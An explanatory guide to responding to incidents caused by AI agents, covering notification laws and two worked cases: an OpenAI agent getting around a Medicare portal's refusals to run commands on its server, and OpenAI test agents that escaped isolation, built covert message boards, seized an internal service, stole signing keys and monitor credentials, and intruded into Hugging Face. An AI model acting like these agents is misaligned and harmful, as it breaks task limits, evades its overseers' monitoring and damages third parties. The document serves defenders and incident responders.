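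Replacing credentials can take longer than planned, even for specialists. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) learned that administrative credentials for its cloud systems were in a public repository on a contractor's personal GitHub account. *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency hid the repository, kept a copy for investigators, took its development environment offline and reset the credentials. Connections to the systems of federal and industry partners slowed the replacement, according to *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (Help Net Security, 2026). The agency also had to write a response plan for GitHub and cloud incidents during the incident because it had none. No AI agent was involved, but a coding agent that published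 the same credentials would create the same work. An up-to-date list of the programs that use each credential would save much of that time.

When exposed keys belong to other people, warning them quickly is part of containment. In October 2026, the company behind the coding tool OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for AI providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in one night. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, relaying an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust, points out that only the account holder can revoke such a key with the provider that issued it, and that the holder may not know about the leak.

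If the agent sent a link instead of a file, the retailer should revoke the link at once, then check the access log to see whether anyone had already downloaded the data. If nobody had, the retailer has prevented the leak.

The retailer should also ask the recipient to delete the file and to confirm in writing whether anyone opened, forwarded or backed it up. This is worthwhile if the agent sent the file to the wrong customer, who has little reason to keep it. It is probably useless against a thief, and even an honest recipient may overlook a backup.

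Platforms can remove public copies. Mondaq reports that after an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests targeted an open-source project, GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with the institute to remove what the agent had posted and notify affected users. A removal request should list the web address of every known copy and ask the platform to preserve its access logs before deleting anything.

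Finally, the retailer can watch for signs that someone is using the data. If the file included a fictitious customer with her own email address, any message to that address suggests that somebody has the list. Other signs are attempts to log in to the 4,000 accounts and customers' reports of fake messages. A month without such signs is weak evidence of safety, because names, addresses and bank details remain useful for much longer.

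### Notification deadlines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so it applies to the customer records whichever of the four causes was responsible. Article 33 requires the *controller* (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

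Under Article 34 of the GDPR, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It need not tell them if encryption prevents the thief from reading the data. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead, which may help a retailer that can't identify its 4,000 customers.

Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may carry out a short investigation first. Suppose a monitor flags a large attachment at 14:00 on Monday, and at 16:00 a reviewer opens it and finds customers' names. The retailer's 72 hours start at 16:00 and end at 16:00 on Thursday. The retailer should not leave the alert unread to gain time, because under the guidance the investigation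 should be prompt. If a vendor runs the agent and processes the data on the retailer's behalf, the vendor must tell the retailer without undue delay, and the 72 hours normally start when the retailer is told.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. Responders should check whether these changes apply before relying on them.

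Under other laws, the notification deadline runs from a different point. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, it runs from the day an organisation discovered a breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so a hospital that ignored its alerts may already have used up part of its time. The AI-specific laws in the table mostly concern the companies that develop AI.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | When the clock starts | Limit | Status |
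|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller, to the data protection authority | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | In force |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller, to the people affected | Awareness of a high risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| HIPAA | Health providers and insurers, to patients | Actual or reasonably expected discovery | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | In force |
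| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to market surveillance authorities | A likely causal link, with an outer limit from awareness | Immediately; at most 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | Discovery | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
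| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers few systems, if any. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

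California's SB 53 covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A frontier developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A leak of 4,000 shopping records would not qualify, and the retailer is not a frontier developer.

A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

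### When nobody knows whether an agent was the cause

Uncertainty about the cause does not extend the GDPR notification deadline. If the retailer first assumes that an employee sent the file and learns on Wednesday that the agent did, the deadline is still Thursday at 16:00. Article 33 lets the controller provide information in stages, so the retailer can first report that a file with 4,000 people's details left through the support agent's account and that it is still investigating why.

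The cause matters more under Article 73, which requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, so it applies even if the provider is still investigating the cause.

The cause matters most for the term *control incident*, which three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) defined in October 2026. According to National Law Review, it means that one or more agents, without instruction from the operator or an attacker, took significant actions that broke explicit or implicit limits on their task or undermined human oversight. An event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident is a "near-miss".

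The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system.

If the support agent attached the whole customer database without being told to, the leak could be a control incident. If it was following hidden text in an email, the leak would not be a control incident, because the definition counts an attacker's instruction as an instruction. The 4,000 customers need the same warning either way. The BeyondTrust article objects that the distinction is hard to apply, because responders can at first see which credentials were used but seldom why. That is a good objection to using the definition to decide whom to warn, but a weaker one to using it to classify incidents after the investigation.

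The agencies' practices create no legal duty to report. The agencies ask organisations to meet existing legal obligations first, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. An earlier NIST workshop presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge.

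The practices also call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and for giving their responders timelines and transcripts. Organisations should inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they can also apply to companies that deploy them.

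### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an evaluation. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

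OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, in an email that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email and reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It also viewed non-public aggregate health statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

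OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. The government believed the agent had accessed no personal information, but was still investigating when it announced the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent had also contacted three other government sites, but that deputy prime minister Richard Marles said these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. He called the impact "relatively minor".

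The access took place early on 19 June, Australian Eastern time, and the government received notice just under 83 days later, on 10 September. The usual count of 84 days mixes time zones, because it starts from 18 June, the date of the access in another time zone.

| Stage | Dates, Australian Eastern time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
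| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From the reading to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, which explains the first 54 days of the delay. It attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that he also objected to the company giving notice by emailing a public mailbox for security tips.

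The criticism of the 29 days seems fair. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the confirmed details later, as the GDPR allows for personal data. Although the agent had apparently taken no patient records, the server may have remained open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

The government was slow too. Its systems had not detected the access, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The prime minister's office learned of the incident only nine days after the email. Services Australia started work on the email on the second business day, within the two or three business days that CISA and its allies recommend for acknowledging a researcher's report. That timescale is reasonable for a possible flaw, but too slow for a break-in that has already happened. The researcher who found CISA's leaked keys got no reply to nine warning emails, and the agency learned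 of the leak only when a reporter asked about it, according to Help Net Security. CISA later admitted its reporting channels were not well defined. An organisation should therefore publish a contact for urgent incidents and make sure somebody monitors it.

Late notice can also arrive after the evidence has been deleted. In the TechRadar article, Mitiga's co-founder warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. An agency with that limit would have lost its entries for 19 June on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. Anyone who receives a notice should therefore suspend log deletion before checking whether the notice is correct.

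None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to notify Australia sooner. The GDPR and HIPAA protect personal data, and the agent apparently did not access any. The AI laws cover high-risk systems or much more serious harm. An operator whose agent enters another organisation's system should therefore notify that organisation promptly, even when no law sets a deadline.

### What companies disclose

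The delay in the Medicare case was longer than the 70-day median in the security company Manifold's ledger, which covers 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Companies gave the agent's exact model and version in only 12% of these incidents, about seven, according to IT Brew. Without those details, another company that runs the same kind of agent can't tell whether it has the same problem.

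Manifold, which compiled the ledger, sells security for AI systems. The ledger can include only incidents that became public, and its total depends on what counts as an incident. Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four AI companies between July and October 2026, but his own tally of reports and documented cases is more than 80.

A common format would make disclosures easier to compare. Eurasia Review proposes a short record of the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond that task, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. The public version would omit personal data and details of exploitable weaknesses. Affected organisations need some of those details, however, and Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti suggests in IT Brew that this may mean contacting users before publishing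 anything. The retailer should likewise write to the 4,000 customers in the leaked file before it issues a press release, because fraudsters will also learn from the announcement that customers are expecting a message about their data.

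## A worked case: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment, and from 11 to 13 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face spent a week responding without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

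Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published in August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review leaves out the earlier warnings and the later response.

| Date (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
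| 27 June | Gets an alert about the agents and lets the test continue | – |
| 5–6 July | Finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and rebuilds it | – |
| 7 July | Resumes its hacking tests | – |
| 11–13 July | Does not notice the intrusion | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | – | Discloses the intrusion, responsible model unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data are affected | – |
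| 19 July | Gets a new alert and starts stopping the test | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and calls Hugging Face | Recognises the credentials |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | – |

### Two warnings before the intrusion

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The agents were misusing Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, to leave each other messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

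Agents had created two administrator accounts in the package service the day before. Responders found evidence of the takeover only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the service and made it unavailable. This time they acted quickly, and a rebuilt service was online about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. By then OpenAI had also preserved the old storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, that the company also deleted the agents' messages.

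The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

The repair had closed particular routes but had not changed the agents that had looked for them. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, and deleting the messages could not undo that. The leaders responsible for detection and response also did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had come across it on 27 June.

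### An attacker without a name

The exposure window lasted about 58 hours, from the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July to the last recovered action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July.

How much of that time Hugging Face needed to notice the intrusion is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests detection on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the intrusion was detected "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Both could be true if monitoring tools raised signals on Saturday but nobody recognised an intrusion until Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* supports this reading. It reports that several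 security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were never given a high enough priority for anyone to combine them during the attack.

After cutting off access, Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace theirs. It compared its published packages and container images with their expected fingerprints and found no tampering. The disclosure named no culprit. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whether its model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download.

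### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had touched before it could tell which credentials to replace. Its staff had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents used as a base, and they matched the commands in those logs with their own platform's records. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), this yielded about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, reading them all would take one person more than seven working weeks.

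Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

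The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so an ordinary log search found, according to noze, only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the logs. Replacing only the credentials visible in plain text would have left the agents with the other three quarters.

The 17,600 actions are those the company could recover, so the real total may be higher. Some of the logs came from a server that the agents controlled, so it was important to compare them with the platform's own records. The two companies' timelines still don't fully agree. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, in Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full administrator rights on the outside server at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed time for such access is 11:34. The companies may have had different logs, but a gap of seven and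 a half hours matters to anyone deciding which other records to search.

Refusals like these are predictable, so a security team should choose and test a model for log analysis before an incident. It could also apply in advance to join a provider's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion.

### How the two investigations met

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package service. Responders linked it to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face.

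On 20 July, they examined files that the agents had stored in somebody's account at an outside company and found credentials for Hugging Face among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service.

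The three matches differ in strength. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public websites, so two attackers could have found the same leaked credential independently. The password to the outside account had also leaked publicly. The hostname is much harder to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to a system inside OpenAI. Together the matches were good grounds for telling Hugging Face at once, which OpenAI did, and for announcing the connection the next day.

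The companies had been in touch three days earlier, on 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (Willison's timeline dates this to 16 July). If they had compared hostnames and outside accounts then, they might have made the link before the alert of 19 July. This is an inference, and it assumes Hugging Face had already found the hostname. According to its disclosure, it had extracted technical traces of the attack by then.

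OpenAI could also have searched its research environment's traffic, without any help, for connections to Hugging Face. This would have been a sensible precaution. The disclosure described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on security research software and were active over a weekend when OpenAI was running such a test. OpenAI had also known since 5 July that agents in its research environment could take over an internal service.

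Identifying the responsible company did not establish the cause. In the terms used for the customer records, the agents acted without instructions from a user or an outsider, and the operator's set-up contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's trials. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so unsolvable tasks seem to have pushed agents towards the board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR (2026) counts roughly 1,200 that found a way to communicate and about 700 that took part in the attack. With so many involved, an investigator who looked for a single faulty agent would have missed most of what happened.

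### What the earlier clean-ups had left behind

The alert on 19 July was partly the result of an earlier takeover that OpenAI had not cleaned up. On 13 July, agents had taken over the package service again and stolen the key it uses to sign access tokens. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, so nobody replaced the key or searched for what the agents had stored. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and ready-made code in a part of the service that anyone in the environment could read, and used them to make themselves administrators.

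Hugging Face's clean-up could not have prevented this, since the material was on OpenAI's systems. Shutting down the first model would not have been enough either, because another model's agents could use whatever it had left behind. Replacing the signing key would have made the stolen copy useless, even if responders had missed a file. The agents needed no hidden program to return, so a search only for malicious software could have found nothing even though they could still get back in.

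OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43 that day, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders in that position have to replace the monitor's credentials early and compare its data with another source, because an intruder may be able to interfere with the monitor.

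In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (units of running software) that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, initially cut off all outbound network access for the research workloads, and removed the package service from that environment. It began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and saved copies of the files held in the outside account before removing them.

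The models took longer to shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more *checkpoint* (a saved version of a model) from the same family. The checkpoint had little traffic, which probably made it easy to overlook. A responder should therefore check reports of shutdowns against a list of all running models, compiled independently of the teams that run them.

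### Which public statements changed

Early statements about the incident contained several errors and omissions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, originally described the only customer content accessed as "challenge solutions stored in five datasets", according to the copy skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The corrected version says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the test. The original wording stated what the files contained, which a file name cannot prove.

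Hugging Face also corrected the duration of the recovered campaign to about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its systems. On 30 July, it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up the outside server. Modal, the cloud company that hosted the server, confirmed that its platform was intact.

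In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model". A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that agents had used four accounts on four outside services. It also said the prototype had been deactivated. The next day, the last checkpoint of the same family was found, though it may have been a different version.

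Dubach argues that such changes are not failures if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. That holds for corrections the companies made on their own, but outsiders prompted some of the changes. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers saw this as probing beyond what OpenAI's August report had described, though they found no sign of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but its report dates the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform to 26 May. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, that date is almost two weeks too late.

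### What might have shortened the episode

Nobody can rerun July 2026 with better procedures, so the following table is inference from the published times.

| Procedure | Could have taken effect | Might have prevented | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the test until somebody has explained the alert | 27 June | The outage and the intrusion | OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, and the tests were running again two days later |
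| Restart with a few agents behind a second network barrier | 7 July | The intrusion | A few agents may not find what hundreds found |
| Call in staff at the weekend and cut access an hour after the agents first ran commands | 11 July, 17:07 | The last 45 hours of access to Hugging Face | The agents already held working credentials |
| Exchange hostnames and outside accounts | 17 July | The takeover at OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face may not have found the hostname yet |
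| Stop the test 30 minutes after an unexplained alert | 19 July, 12:33 | The reading of the 956 secrets | Responders may not have known which runs to stop |

OpenAI has adopted versions of two of these. It now has a 30-minute default for unexplained alerts and is building a tool that can halt all tests of one kind. Hugging Face now calls a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

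OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its searches for this behaviour after learning what to look for, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

Stopping the test that day would therefore probably have helped most, provided that OpenAI also set a strict condition for restarting. It would have delayed the evaluation. A rule that stopped every run that behaved oddly would be harder to defend, since research models often behave oddly, but these agents were scanning a network and using a service for something it was never meant to do.

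The company already had the information it needed to stop the runs even earlier. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting disallowed internet access. The company could have had the team report this to the security team, and authorised someone there to suspend the runs, without any new monitoring software.
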